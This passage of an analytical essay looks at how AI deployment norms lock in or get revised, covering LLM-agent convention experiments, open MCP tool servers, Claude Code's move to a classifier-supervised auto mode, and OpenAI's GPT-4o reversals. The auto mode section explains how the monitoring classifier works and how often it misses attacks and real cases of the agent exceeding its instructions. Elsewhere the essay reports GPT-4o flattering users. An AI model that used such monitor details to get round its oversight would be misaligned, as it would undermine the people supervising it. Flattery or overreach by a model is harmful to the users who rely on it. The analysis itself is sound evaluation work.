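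In Arthur's model, chance events that an observer cannot see determine the winner. Here the two options have equal payoffs, yet a forecaster could often predict the winner by running the population a few times beforehand. Testing one agent would not be enough, because the bias appears only when agents interact.

Such a forecast can still fail if the real network differs from the simulated one. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that Passaro and colleagues could compare, the same word won most runs in every network and at every population size they tried. Both exceptions involved OpenAI's GPT-4o. "She" always beat "he" when all 10,000 agents could deal with one another, but "he" won 95 per cent of the time when each agent had only four fixed partners.

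Flint Ashery and colleagues also measured how many committed agents it takes to overturn a convention. The share ranged from 2 per cent for Llama 3 (one agent in a group of 48) to 67 per cent for Llama 2. It was higher when the established letter was the one the group naturally favoured. Populations running on Llama 3.1 that started with the less favoured letter abandoned it without any committed agents. A forecaster would therefore need to know which model the agents run on.

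If one developer ran all the agents, it could reset such a population more easily than a group of people could be reset. The convention exists only in the agents' record of recent rounds, so deleting the record would return them to the start, where the same bias would probably lead them back to the same letter. Replacing the underlying model would change the bias itself, and could end a convention by accident if the new model favoured another option. If the agents belonged to many operators and used different models, a developer could update only its own share. Flint Ashery and colleagues did not test mixed populations.

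*Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) disputes that the conventions emerged spontaneously. It argues that the models may have recognised a well-known game from their training data and reproduced its usual result, and that a rule making agents discard every other option after a match makes agreement almost automatic. The original team's *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) accepts that leaked training data could spoil some experiments but denies that this possibility rules out genuine group effects.

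The objection about discarding options seems weak, because that rule belongs to the theoretical model the team compared its results with. The language models received a list of past rounds and no instruction on how to use it. The team also repeated the game with random six-character strings in place of letters, and biased agreement still appeared. The models could still have recognised the game itself, but that matters less for forecasting AI agents than for drawing conclusions about people, because if training data leads agents to copy one another in an experiment, it may well do so in deployment too.

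A more serious limitation, which also applies to the simulations by Passaro and colleagues, is that nothing is at stake in the choice.

### Firms as adopters

Operators and developers rarely appear as decision-makers in these models. The closest example is *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which simulates a market to study whether insurance would encourage firms to adopt AI. A language model makes decisions for 300 firms in 11 industries as they buy AI services from four vendors over 300 simulated days. Each firm sees at most three vendors at a time, learns what its peers have done, and may suffer losses when its AI system fails.

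By the end of the runs, 84 per cent of firms had adopted AI in a market with insurance, compared with 75 per cent without it. An average of 1.3 firms went bankrupt with insurance and 4.3 without it. Insured firms also stayed with their vendors longer. These are averages from only three pairs of runs.

The model assumes lock-in, since a firm cannot change vendor until its contract comes up for renewal. It tracks whether firms use AI and whose product they buy, but not how they configure or supervise it, so it makes no prediction about logins, permission prompts or logs. Using language models to stand in for firms is another problem, because recent assessments find that such agents behave inconsistently and with biases in social simulations, according to *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026). The same problem applies to the simulated Reddit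 users of Qiu and colleagues, but not to experiments in which the AI agents represent only themselves.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has people play competing AI developers who repeatedly choose between a safe and an unsafe option. Players tended to match their rival's previous choice, while their own previous choice had little effect once the analysis accounted for the rival's. That looks more like a response to competition than a habit. Developers who behaved this way might return to safer practices soon after their rivals did. However, the experiment has only one general measure of safety, so it can't be used to tell which specific practices would change.

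*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) does discuss real developers, but it argues from history, without a formal model. It draws on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners. Before the Challenger launch, engineers had repeatedly seen erosion in the seals of the booster rockets, and each flight that survived it made the next one easier to approve. Barkett and colleagues think AI developers are similarly treating deployments without a disaster as evidence of safety. They add that where a field has no mature standards, current industry practice becomes the baseline.

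This mechanism needs no increasing returns to adoption, because a single firm can drift into a lax practice by itself. It also predicts that practices will become less cautious, whereas Arthur's model does not predict a direction. But Barkett and colleagues chose three thoroughly investigated disasters, and they acknowledge that these show how drift works, not how often it ends in failure. We also can't estimate from these cases how many firms tightened a lax practice before anything went wrong.

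A limited search found no model that has developers or operators choose among specific deployment norms and predicts which norm will persist. In such a model, each operator's payoff would need to depend on other operators' choices, as the delegators' payoffs do in Hila's equation. A single decision by a developer would also need to change many operators' settings, as the built-in values do in the model by Tomašev and colleagues. The model would have to predict something researchers could check, such as the share of tool servers that still accept connections without a login a year after the standard changes.

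## Did open access to AI tool servers persist after the standard changed?

Access to tool servers is a deployment norm that can be used to test lock-in models. MCP had no login rules when it appeared in November 2024 and gained them four months later. Several research teams have since counted the servers that still accept connections from anyone, and in May 2026 about four in ten live servers did. The new rules never made logins mandatory, and many of the open servers seem to have had little worth protecting, so this may not be a case of an early practice outlasting the conditions that produced it.

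### What the standard required

The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) wrote in its first specification (2024) that authentication (establishing who is connecting) and authorization (determining what they may do) were "not currently part of the core MCP specification". Clients and servers could agree on their own method. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the omission to MCP's origins as a tool for connecting programs on one computer.

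In December 2024, the contributor k6l3 (2024) proposed adding logins, noting that any server requiring one would return errors to older clients. Arthur's model depends on this kind of penalty for leaving the majority. One maintainer liked the direction but wanted several more rounds of revision, explaining, "Once it's in, it's hard to change."

The maintainers later replaced this proposal with one that became the login framework of March 2025. The framework uses OAuth 2.1, a version of a widely used standard that lets people log in through a browser and grant an application limited access without giving it their password. The login section of the March 2025 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2025) begins with the rule "Authorization is OPTIONAL for MCP implementations." The same sentence appears in the protocol's June 2025 and November 2025 versions and in its October 2026 working draft.

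| Revision | Must a server ask for a login? | Main change to the login rules |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | No | None exist yet |
| March 2025 | No | OAuth 2.1 framework |
| June 2025 | No | Clients must specify which server a login token is for |
| November 2025 | No | A new way for clients to identify themselves |
| July 2026 | No | Stricter checks on login responses; the older way for clients to identify themselves is on notice of removal |

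MCP servers that use the protocol's login system must follow OAuth 2.1, but operators may leave the login system out. Secondary accounts often blur this distinction. Zhou and colleagues, for example, call OAuth 2.1 "the mandatory framework for HTTP-based authentication flows" from March 2025, which is right only for servers that use the login system. WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login software, describes authorization as still optional in the July 2026 revision.

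The March 2025 change to the standard gave operators their first common way to require a login and let them decide whether to use it. An operator who has run an open server since 2024 has therefore never broken the standard.

### How many servers are open

Zhou and colleagues searched for tool servers with Shodan and FOFA, a similar search engine. They looked for text and hostnames typical of MCP and removed duplicates, which left 28,715 candidate addresses. They sent each address the handshake an MCP client uses to open a connection, and kept the 7,973 that gave a valid MCP reply. Two researchers checked 100 of these by hand and found one mistake.

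| Access practice | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No login | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or key that the operator gives to each client | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Zhou and colleagues also looked inside a random selection of the open servers. Most were tests or demonstrations and did not appear to hold sensitive data. One was a company's internal customer database that let anyone who connected query more than 5,000 records with names, addresses and phone numbers. The paper doesn't estimate how many of the 3,233 open servers fall into each group, so the 40.55 per cent figure measures how common open access is but not how much harm it could do.

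The true share of open servers may be somewhat lower. A server that rejects unauthenticated clients before completing the handshake might give no valid reply and so be left out of the count. The search engines may also miss servers behind firewalls or on private networks, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge.

### Why the counts do not form a trend

Other teams have counted tool servers at other dates, and it is tempting to line up the results.

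| Source | Date | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldberg | July 2025 | Shodan search for servers that answer without a login | 1,862 servers; all 119 checked by hand were open |
| Censys | 28 April 2026 | Its own internet scan for servers that list their tools without a login | 12,520 servers |
| Zhou and colleagues | May 2026 | FOFA and Shodan searches, then a handshake | 3,233 open servers out of 7,973 |
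| Padilla | July 2026 | Eleven sources, then active tests | 91.8% of 414 servers had no OAuth |

Goldberg's *Exposing the Unseen* reports a search by the security company Knostic, which found servers by looking for ones that replied without a login. Every server Knostic checked was therefore open. *MCP Servers on the Internet*, by the internet-scanning company Censys, counts servers in the same way. Because neither count includes servers that require a login, neither can show what share of servers are open. That share can fall even as the number of open servers grows. If open servers rose from 2,000 to 12,000 while all servers rose from 2,500 to 30,000, the open share would fall from 80 to 40 per cent.

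Scanner coverage also changes. Censys started looking for MCP on 24 April 2026, found 12,520 services by 28 April, and had more than 21,000 by 6 May. Setting up 8,500 servers in eight days would be far faster than the usual pace, so most of this growth probably came from the scanner finding servers that already existed. Treating the counts of open servers as a trend would give an elevenfold rise from July 2025 to early May 2026, then an 85 per cent fall to Zhou's figure in the same month.

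*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) appears to find far more open servers than Zhou and colleagues, partly because it counts all servers without OAuth, including those that aren't open because they require a fixed token. Of Zhou and colleagues' servers, 69.55 per cent lack OAuth. The rest of the gap may reflect which servers Padilla could test, because servers open to anyone are easier to audit. TrendAI's *MCP Security* uses a narrower criterion and reports 492 servers with neither a client login nor encryption.

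Even a correct count can mislead when it is repeated later. Techzine's *Rapid adoption of AI agents exposes structural weakness in MCP* attributes the figure 1,862 to "a recent scan", but the article is about an agent that became popular in January 2026, half a year after Knostic's search. Counts that depend on automated judgements need even more care. *Rethinking MCP Security* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing security scanners rate 96.89 per cent of MCP servers as risky, but that fewer than half of the alerts checked by hand were correct.

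Measuring a trend requires the same method at two dates, preferably on the same servers. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) come closest to this in *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*. They drew 1,000 random entries from MCP's official registry, a public list of servers, and contacted each one without credentials on 24 October and 24 November 2026. In October, 626 servers completed a handshake and 292 refused for lack of credentials. The rest were unreachable or gave no usable reply.

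Of the 626 servers that answered in October, 540 answered again in November, 8 demanded credentials, and 78 were unreachable or gave no usable reply. Of the 292 that had refused in October, 6 now answered. About 1 per cent of the open servers had added credential checks in a month, and almost as many servers had removed them. The handshake is an imperfect guide because a server can complete it and still ask for a login before anyone uses a tool, and one month is a short time. But this is direct evidence that few existing servers change their practice from one month to the next.

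### Lock-in and its rivals

Open access would be locked in if operators wanted everyone to move to logins but kept their own servers open for fear of losing clients that don't support them. k6l3's warning about older clients shows that this fear was justified in December 2024. Open access was probably risk-dominant then, since operators couldn't tell which clients would support logins. By 2026 the fear looks outdated. Nearly 60 per cent of the live servers that Zhou and colleagues found required some credential. They also tested OAuth servers with the coding assistant VS Code Copilot, so an operator who adds a login can still reach at least one major client.

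Each of the three access practices had a share between 29 and 41 per cent. This looks more like the version of Arthur's model in which returns level off and options coexist than like a market about to settle on one practice. But this is a single measurement, so a slow drift towards one of them is still possible.

Four other explanations need no pressure from other operators.

The standard makes logins optional, so an operator can follow it and still run an open server. The Model Context Protocol guide for developers strongly recommends a login when a server handles a user's own data or when the operator needs to know who did what, but not for every server.

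Some servers may be open because they have nothing to protect. This would explain why most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled were tests and demonstrations. Censys thinks many of the 12,520 servers it found may be personal projects, experiments or dummy deployments. Some may be decoys that researchers set up to study attackers. In Arthur's terms, the operators of servers with nothing to protect are R-agents.

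Some operators appear to have copied example code. Censys found that 42.6 per cent of services offered the same set of tools as at least one other service. Another 69 were named "weather", probably after a tutorial example, and 83 had the name of a software framework, FastAPI. Operators who don't rename a template may not change its access settings either. But the overlap in tools could also come from one operator running many copies, since a single address hosted 177 services.

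Ready-made software can pass on an open setting in the same way. Until release 0.6.3, mcp-router, a program that puts several tool servers behind one address, accepted connections from any machine that could reach it and required a token only if the operator had turned that check on. According to *CVE-2026-81094* (2026), a notice from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, the program now accepts only local connections by default and will not start without a token if other machines can reach it.

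Hosting companies may have a similar influence. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026), a study of servers in two public registries in June 2025, reports a strong correlation between a server's hosting platform and whether it requires a login. The correlation may arise because operators accept whatever their platform sets up, or because operators who care about logins choose certain platforms.

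In Censys's scan, 89.4 per cent of services reported the March 2025 version of the protocol, although two newer versions existed. This figure probably overstates how many operators had failed to update, because a server normally replies with the version a client requests if it supports it, and Censys's scanner may have requested the March 2025 version. When Wang and colleagues requested the November 2025 version in November 2026, 338 of the 523 servers that completed the older kind of handshake returned it.

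Servers also turn over quickly, which is hard to reconcile with a large stock of forgotten ones. Padilla confirmed 464 servers in one run, and 41.6 per cent of them had disappeared three days later, though some may only have been temporarily offline. In the registry sample, 581 of the 991 entries with a known history first appeared after late August 2026, too recently to be left over from before March 2025. If open access is common among these newer entries, recent operators must be choosing or inheriting it.

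The evidence supports lock-in less than any other explanation. An open server gains little from other servers being open now that clients can handle logins, and the other explanations account for most of what the surveys found. It is harder to say how much each of those explanations contributes.

### Data that would separate the explanations

The most useful missing figure is the share of servers that are open, broken down by date of creation. Suppose a third of today's servers date from 2025. The overall share would be 40 per cent if 80 per cent of those servers and 20 per cent of newer ones were open, but also if 40 per cent of each group were open. The first pattern would suggest that old servers keep a practice that new operators have abandoned. The second would mean that new operators are as likely as old ones to leave their servers open.

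The explanations predict different things about the two groups.

| Explanation | Servers created recently | Servers from 2025 that still run |
|---|---|---|
| Lock-in through client support | Often open, even with private data | Often open, even with private data |
| Optional rule, nothing to protect | Open if the content is public | Open if the content is public |
| Copied code | Open if today's templates are | Open if the templates of 2025 were |
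| Operators who do not update | Mostly closed | Mostly open |

Date alone won't separate the first two rows, so researchers would also need to record what each server holds. They could test lock-in more directly by surveying operators on whether they would add a login if every client supported one, since operators would then be answering about a joint move. To test the effect of copied code, researchers could compare servers built from a template before and after its developer changed the access setting.

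If open test servers disappear within days while companies' login-protected servers stay up for years, the surviving servers from 2025 will look more secure than that year's servers were. To avoid this bias, researchers would have to list servers when they first appear and then follow them, including the ones that vanish. Wang and colleagues have made a start with public data that record whether each server refused a connection for lack of credentials. Matching these data with the dates in the registry would give a first estimate for listed servers, though it would miss the unlisted ones that Shodan and FOFA find.

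### An old registration method that maintainers kept

MCP's rules for identifying clients are a clearer sign of pressure from an installed base. Under OAuth, an application needs an identifier before it can use a login system. Developers usually register for one manually, which is impractical when a client may connect to thousands of servers its developer has never heard of.

The March 2025 specification strongly recommended Dynamic Client Registration, in which the client registers itself automatically with each new login system. A commenter on k6l3's proposal had already pointed out that few login systems seemed to support it. In November 2025 the maintainers added another method, Client ID Metadata Documents, which uses a web address as the client's identifier. The login system looks there for a description of the client, so the client doesn't need to register.

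The maintainers preferred the new method but did not drop the old one. The November 2025 specification gives clients an order to follow:

1. Use an identifier agreed in advance, if there is one.
2. Use the new method, if the login system supports it.
3. Fall back on Dynamic Client Registration.
4. Ask the user to enter the details.

The July 2026 revision marks the older method as deprecated, so new software should not adopt it, but keeps it for login systems that don't support the new one (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The first revision on or after 28 July 2027 is the earliest that can remove it (Model Context Protocol, *Deprecated Features*, 2026), because a policy adopted in the July 2026 revision guarantees at least twelve months between deprecation and removal. The maintainers may keep the method for longer. Even if they remove it on the earliest date, it will have lasted 20 months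 after they started recommending something else.

The reason for keeping the old method is documented, whereas researchers have to guess why operators leave servers open. A client that dropped the method would lose access to login systems that support no other, and a login system that dropped it would shut out older clients. Neither side gains by dropping it first, the situation Farrell and Saloner describe for an installed base.

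The old method was still common in 2026. Zhou and colleagues found that 1,118 of the 2,428 OAuth servers, or 46 per cent, advertised it. However, 387 of those servers were duplicates of others, so there were fewer independent operators, and another 50 advertised the method without offering it. Compatibility is one likely reason for the method's popularity, but Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers often use it because ready-made login software includes it, the same copied-code explanation as before.

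This is a mild kind of lock-in because a login system can support both methods at once. Operators lose nothing by adding the new method, so the old one can't prevent its adoption. But the old method can survive for a long time as a fallback, because removing it brings operators little benefit and may drive some users away.

The opening handshake has followed the same course. The July 2026 revision removed it so that each request could stand on its own, but most existing software can still use it. GitHub (2026) told users of its tool server that they didn't need to do anything because the main development kits had stayed compatible with the older protocol. Wang and colleagues found that 79.7 per cent of the servers whose protocol they could identify responded only to the old handshake in October 2026, and 72.9 per cent did in November.

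Some of that fall came from servers that could no longer be identified. Of the 422 servers that supported only the old handshake in October and could still be identified in November, 27 had added the new protocol and none had dropped the old one. Wang and colleagues therefore advise developers who want their clients to reach most servers to keep supporting the old handshake. This advice is sensible for each developer, but as long as developers follow it, server operators have little reason to upgrade.

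It is also hard to forecast from these 27 upgrades how long the remaining servers will take to upgrade. If 6.4 per cent of them upgraded each month, half would have done so after about 10 months. But 16 of the 27 upgrades were under one domain, which suggests that a single operator or hosting platform made most of them. Without that domain, the rate is 2.7 per cent, and half would upgrade in about two years. Wang and colleagues' range for the rate, which allows for servers that share a domain, is 1.6 to 16.4 per cent, so half could take anywhere from four months to three and a half years.

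### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an AI agent that people run on their own computers or on rented servers. It can execute commands, edit files and send email for its user. It became popular within days in late January 2026, under the earlier names Clawdbot and Moltbot. Underhill (2026), in *OpenClaw's Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet*, reports that Censys counted 21,639 instances reachable from the internet on 31 January. (The figure happens to resemble Censys's count of MCP servers in May, but they are different things.)

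According to Underhill, most of these reachable instances still required a token before anyone could use them. A count of reachable agents therefore can't be compared with the 40.55 per cent of tool servers that required no login.

Sources differ on the cause of the exposure. Techzine connects it to MCP's optional logins and to developers who hurriedly set up the agent on rented servers. Underhill writes that OpenClaw is designed to accept connections only from the machine it runs on, and that its documentation recommends a protected tunnel for remote access. If that is right, operators of the 21,639 instances had changed the default for convenience, much as many MongoDB operators did. Underhill describes the software as of the start of February 2026, so it is unclear how the earliest releases behaved and whether the developers changed the default before then. Only a later count by the same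 method could show whether exposure rose or fell afterward.

The risky setting in mcp-router came from the program, so a safer default protects every operator who installs the new release and keeps that default. A safer default would do much less for OpenClaw if its operators had already rejected one. In that case, its developers would need to make safe remote access easier than the shortcut people were taking.

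## How far can a developer change a norm from the centre?

Arthur's 1983 model rules out central revision by assumption. Each adopter keeps the chosen technology for good, with the design it had when they chose it. Arthur also assumes that both technologies are open to everyone and that nobody can manipulate them, and he notes that patented techniques and trade secrets break this condition. An AI product that updates itself also breaks the assumption that adopters keep the design they chose, because the developer can change a copy that a user chose a year ago.

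### Switching installs that already exist

The extension below is an illustration and does not come from Arthur. It uses the same invented payoffs as the tool-server example, so every newcomer picks open access (A) once A is at least 7 installs ahead and logins (B) once B is at least 5 installs ahead.

Suppose A has 100 installs and B has none, and one developer's update switches $m$ of them to B. Each switched install takes one from A and adds one to B, so A's lead becomes

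$$d = 100 - 2m.$$

The lock-in on A ends when the lead falls to 6, which takes 47 switched installs. The market locks in on B when B is at least 5 ahead, which takes 53.

| Installs switched to B | A's lead | Chance that A still wins |
|---|---|---|
| 46 | 8 | 100% |
| 47 | 6 | 92% |
| 48 | 4 | 75% |
| 49 | 2 | 58% |
| 50 | 0 | 42% |
| 51 | −2 | 25% |
| 52 | −4 | 8% |
| 53 | −6 | 0% |

If the developer switches 46 installs, newcomers keep choosing A, and if it switches 53, they all choose B. The gap between these thresholds does not widen as the market grows. With 1,000 installs the thresholds are 497 and 503, so the developer needs to switch about half of all installs, whatever the size of the market.

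With subsidies, as in the earlier example, it takes 94 paid newcomers in a row choosing B to cut the lead to 6. An update does the same with 47 installs and no payments.

Users can often change a setting back, but whether they want to depends on how many others moved at the same time. If the update reaches only 10 installs, A is still 80 ahead, and going back is worth about 40 to each of the ten, far more than either type's natural preference. If 53 have moved, B is 6 ahead. That lead is worth 3, so even an operator who prefers open access by 2.2 has no reason to return. A developer who updates 80 installs at once could therefore lose 27 of them to users who revert and still tip the market. A slow rollout is the cautious way to release software, but it gives the early recipients a reason to revert.

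The developer can therefore change the norm for all operators at once, which the operators cannot arrange themselves. It does so without their agreement, even though those who prefer open access would have voted against the change.

### Steering only new installs

Many developers, like MongoDB's, can choose the setting for new installations but cannot reach copies that already run on other people's machines.

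Suppose the developer can steer a share $q$ of new installs to B, and everyone else picks A because A has locked in. After $n$ new installs, A's lead is

$$d = 100 + (1 - 2q)\,n.$$

The lead shrinks only if $q$ is more than one half.

| Share of new installs steered to B | What happens to A's lead of 100 | New installs until the lead is 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | Grows without limit | Never |
| 50% | Stays at 100 | Never |
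| 55% | Shrinks | 940 |
| 60% | Shrinks | 470 |
| 75% | Shrinks | 188 |
| 100% | Shrinks | 94 |

At 60 per cent, the developer has to keep steering for about 20 more installs after the lead reaches 6, until B locks in. If it stops steering at 6, A will probably still win.

Steering less than half still gives B a share of the market. At 40 per cent, that share approaches 40 per cent, but B never catches up with the old norm and nobody picks it unprompted. B therefore lasts only as long as the steering does.

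The requirement eases a little if old installs disappear. If operators retire servers at random and the total stays at 100, B's share of the remaining servers drifts towards the share of new installs that the developer steers. Steering 47 per cent is then enough on average to end the lock-in, and a somewhat smaller share can be enough by chance. Tool servers turn over fast, which helps anyone who controls what new ones look like.

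### Claude Code stops asking

This arithmetic assumes that each install makes other installs of the same kind more attractive. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a test of central revision where that is barely true. It edits files and runs commands on its user's computer, and its original default was to ask for approval before every file write and shell command, a setting that Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls "purposefully conservative".

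That announcement introduced an alternative, auto mode, as an optional preview. In auto mode, a second AI model, the classifier, checks the agent's actions and blocks risky ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, describes the process. Reading files and editing them inside the project need no check, because these actions either change nothing or are easy to review afterwards. Everything else goes to the classifier, which first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, tuned to err towards blocking, and then reasons at length about any action it flagged. It sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand again.

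Anthropic turned this option into the default in stages.

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| March | Auto mode appears as an option |
| 7 August | Anthropic announces the new default |
| 14 August | New sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans start in auto mode |
| 28 September | Terminal and VS Code sessions on all other plans and providers follow |
| Last week of October | Scheduled start of the same default in most of Anthropic's Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team |

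Hall (2026) confirmed in *PSA*, a report for the news site 9to5Mac, that the August switch took effect on the planned day. The switch did not apply to users who had pinned another setting or to Team customers whose administrator had chosen one. Users who had set a different default without pinning it might see a single prompt offering auto mode.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), customers using Claude Enterprise, the Claude API or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft kept the old setting in August because administrators needed time to review the change. They had about six weeks, as Anthropic's Claude Code changelog records the switch for every plan and provider on 28 September. From that release on, terminal and VS Code sessions ask for permission by default only if someone has set a mode that does so.

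### Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic's case for the change is that people had stopped reading the prompts. Users approved 97 per cent of them, according to the August announcement, up from 93 per cent in the March post. A high approval rate is weak evidence alone, since most commands are harmless and should be approved. Stronger evidence is that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents for the work ahead, so the same people do push back when a question seems worth reading.

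Users' settings show the same pattern. As of June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules allowed any script in a language such as Python, which in effect lets any command run. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission prompts.

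Anthropic recruited 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing harmful. The testers caught it 143 times (13.6 per cent). Given the same commands, auto mode blocked 937 (89 per cent).

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
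|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Testers blocked about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in the session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's block rate stayed flat.

The testers had nothing of their own to protect, which may have made them careless, but they knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. The gap is too wide for either effect to explain, but 13.6 per cent is not a reliable estimate of how often a professional engineer would catch a command that would delete the company's database.

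Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for it. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

This comparison is weaker than the experiment. The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they depend on how often the safety systems flag each mode. If the systems flagged 1 per cent of manual sessions and 3 per cent of auto mode sessions, the rates of serious harm across all sessions would be 0.063 per cent for manual mode and 0.072 per cent for auto mode, making auto mode slightly worse. Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates. Auto mode was also optional at the time,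 so the people who chose it may have differed from other users in skill or type of work.

Anthropic is assessing its own product and has a commercial interest in the answer. It reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans produce about 25 per cent more pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). Outside companies ran parts of the testing, but Anthropic commissioned the work and decided what to publish. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, wrote synthetic attacks against the classifier, which missed 12 per cent of them at first and 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened it.

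The March post is less favourable to auto mode than the August post. The classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. Anthropic wrote that the switch is "arguably a regression" for a person who reviews every action carefully, and that auto mode does not replace careful human review on important systems. The August post compares auto mode with the typical user instead. Both comparisons can be right, since careful reviewers seem to be rare.

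### A default that followed the norm

Anthropic changed the formal default within a week of announcing the change, and extended it to nearly all remaining customers within two months. Judged by the settings page, a norm that had held since the product's first release disappeared quickly.

But users' behaviour had already changed before the default did in August. The norm was for a person to decide on each risky action, but by the summer nobody was asked in a quarter of sessions, and in most of the others the person clicked "approve" almost every time. So the case is good evidence that a developer can change a default fast, but weak evidence that it can change what people do.

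A developer's change to permission prompts is no evidence that central revision can break a lock-in, because there was no lock-in. One person's use of the prompts brings other users almost no benefit, so the barriers in Arthur's model are too far apart to matter. The developer does not need to reach 47 installs out of 100, because each user it reaches just gets a different setting.

Reversing the change would be a harder test. Anthropic could make asking the default again in a single release, since the old mode still exists under the name "Manual", but it could not make users read the prompts. Showing fewer prompts might help a little, and auto mode does that by asking the user only when something has gone wrong. But the testers let through more than four in five dangerous commands even early in a session, before fatigue could have set in, which suggests that the benefit would be limited.

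The August change increased supervision for some users. Anthropic explains that auto mode sets aside users' broad rules for letting any script run, because those rules would let commands skip the classifier. Among users who accepted the new default, those who had switched off nearly all checks this way now have more supervision, while those who used to read every command have less. A count of how many users kept "the norm of asking" would miss both effects.

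### Two reversals of GPT-4o

Most Claude Code users had little reason to miss the prompts. OpenAI twice changed something users cared about and backed down within days both times.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that the new version flattered them and endorsed plainly bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April and finished within about a day for free users, with paying users to follow. It later explained that it had given more weight to new training signals, including users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Small trials with users had looked good before the release, although some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

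The second reversal went in the opposite direction. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT's menu. Many users protested, and some wrote that they had lost a companion. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised within about a day that paying subscribers could have GPT-4o back, and OpenAI restored it within the week.

In April OpenAI restored the earlier version as the default for everybody, but in August it kept GPT-5 as the default and restored GPT-4o only as an option that paying users had to look for.

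A developer can also undo its own recent change far more easily than it can end something that users have lived with for a year. OpenAI started to withdraw the April update after three days, when users had had little time to get used to it and the previous version was still available. The update was embarrassing OpenAI in public, so the company had little reason to defend it. By August, GPT-4o had been available for fifteen months, long enough for people to build habits around it or become attached to it.

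The protest kept GPT-4o available for about six more months. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT, and it did so on 13 February. It said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. Given ChatGPT's size, that could be several hundred thousand people. Some of them protested again, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision.

This suggests that a developer can remove a practice some users defend by changing the default first, keeping the old way as an option, and waiting for fewer people to choose it. Most of those 99.9 per cent never made a decision about GPT-4o. They used whatever ChatGPT offered, and most had no reason to protest when OpenAI removed the option. The 0.1 per cent is therefore a poor measure of how many people preferred the old model, just as the number of people who keep a default is a poor measure of how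 many would have chosen it.

User protest therefore limits sudden changes but only weakly limits gradual ones. It also depends on users noticing the change. People could tell that ChatGPT's tone had changed, but they are much less likely to notice a change in how long an operator keeps its logs.

### Integrations, pins and copies

Business customers have more power to resist changes than individual users do, because a sudden change can break software they have built on a model. When OpenAI took GPT-4o out of ChatGPT in August 2025, it left the model available to developers through its API, the interface through which other companies' programs use its models. ChatGPT users, who had no contracts or code that depended on the model, lost access overnight.

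Notice periods are the usual compromise. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* record that on 30 October 2026 the company marked a faster version of an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, for removal on 30 November, after which requests for the faster version return an error. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol guarantee twelve months' notice. The difference fits the contrast between one owner and many independent parties, since Anthropic has to warn its customers but doesn't have to wait for anyone else to stop supporting the old feature.

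Customers can also refuse changes in advance by pinning a setting so that a new default does not apply. Claude Code administrators can pin a starting mode for a whole organisation or turn auto mode off. In September 2026 Anthropic added a setting that limits an organisation to the exact model versions on its list, which blocks new releases until someone adds them. When Claude Fable 5.2 came out in November, Anthropic moved users who had picked the previous version to the new one. This happened at once on Pro and Max plans, but on Team and Enterprise plans it waited until the organisation allowed it.

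A customer can also decline to update. In Claude Code, auto mode is the starting mode on every plan only from version 2.1.283, according to Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode*. An Enterprise customer that stays on an earlier version keeps the old default without setting anything, but misses the security fixes in later updates.

In the worked example, the developer cannot switch pinned installs. If operators pin 48 of the 100 installs, the developer can switch at most 52, which may end the lock-in on A but cannot guarantee a win for B. If they pin 54, it can switch only 46, and the lock-in holds. Pins protect customers from changes they dislike, and for the same reason they can keep a bad practice in place after its developer has abandoned it.

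Organisations can also make central revisions for their own members. Garner Health, one of Anthropic's customers, used the administrator's settings to make auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. A forecaster therefore needs to know whether a developer's change to the default for individuals or an organisation's decision to adopt or block it will govern a given user.

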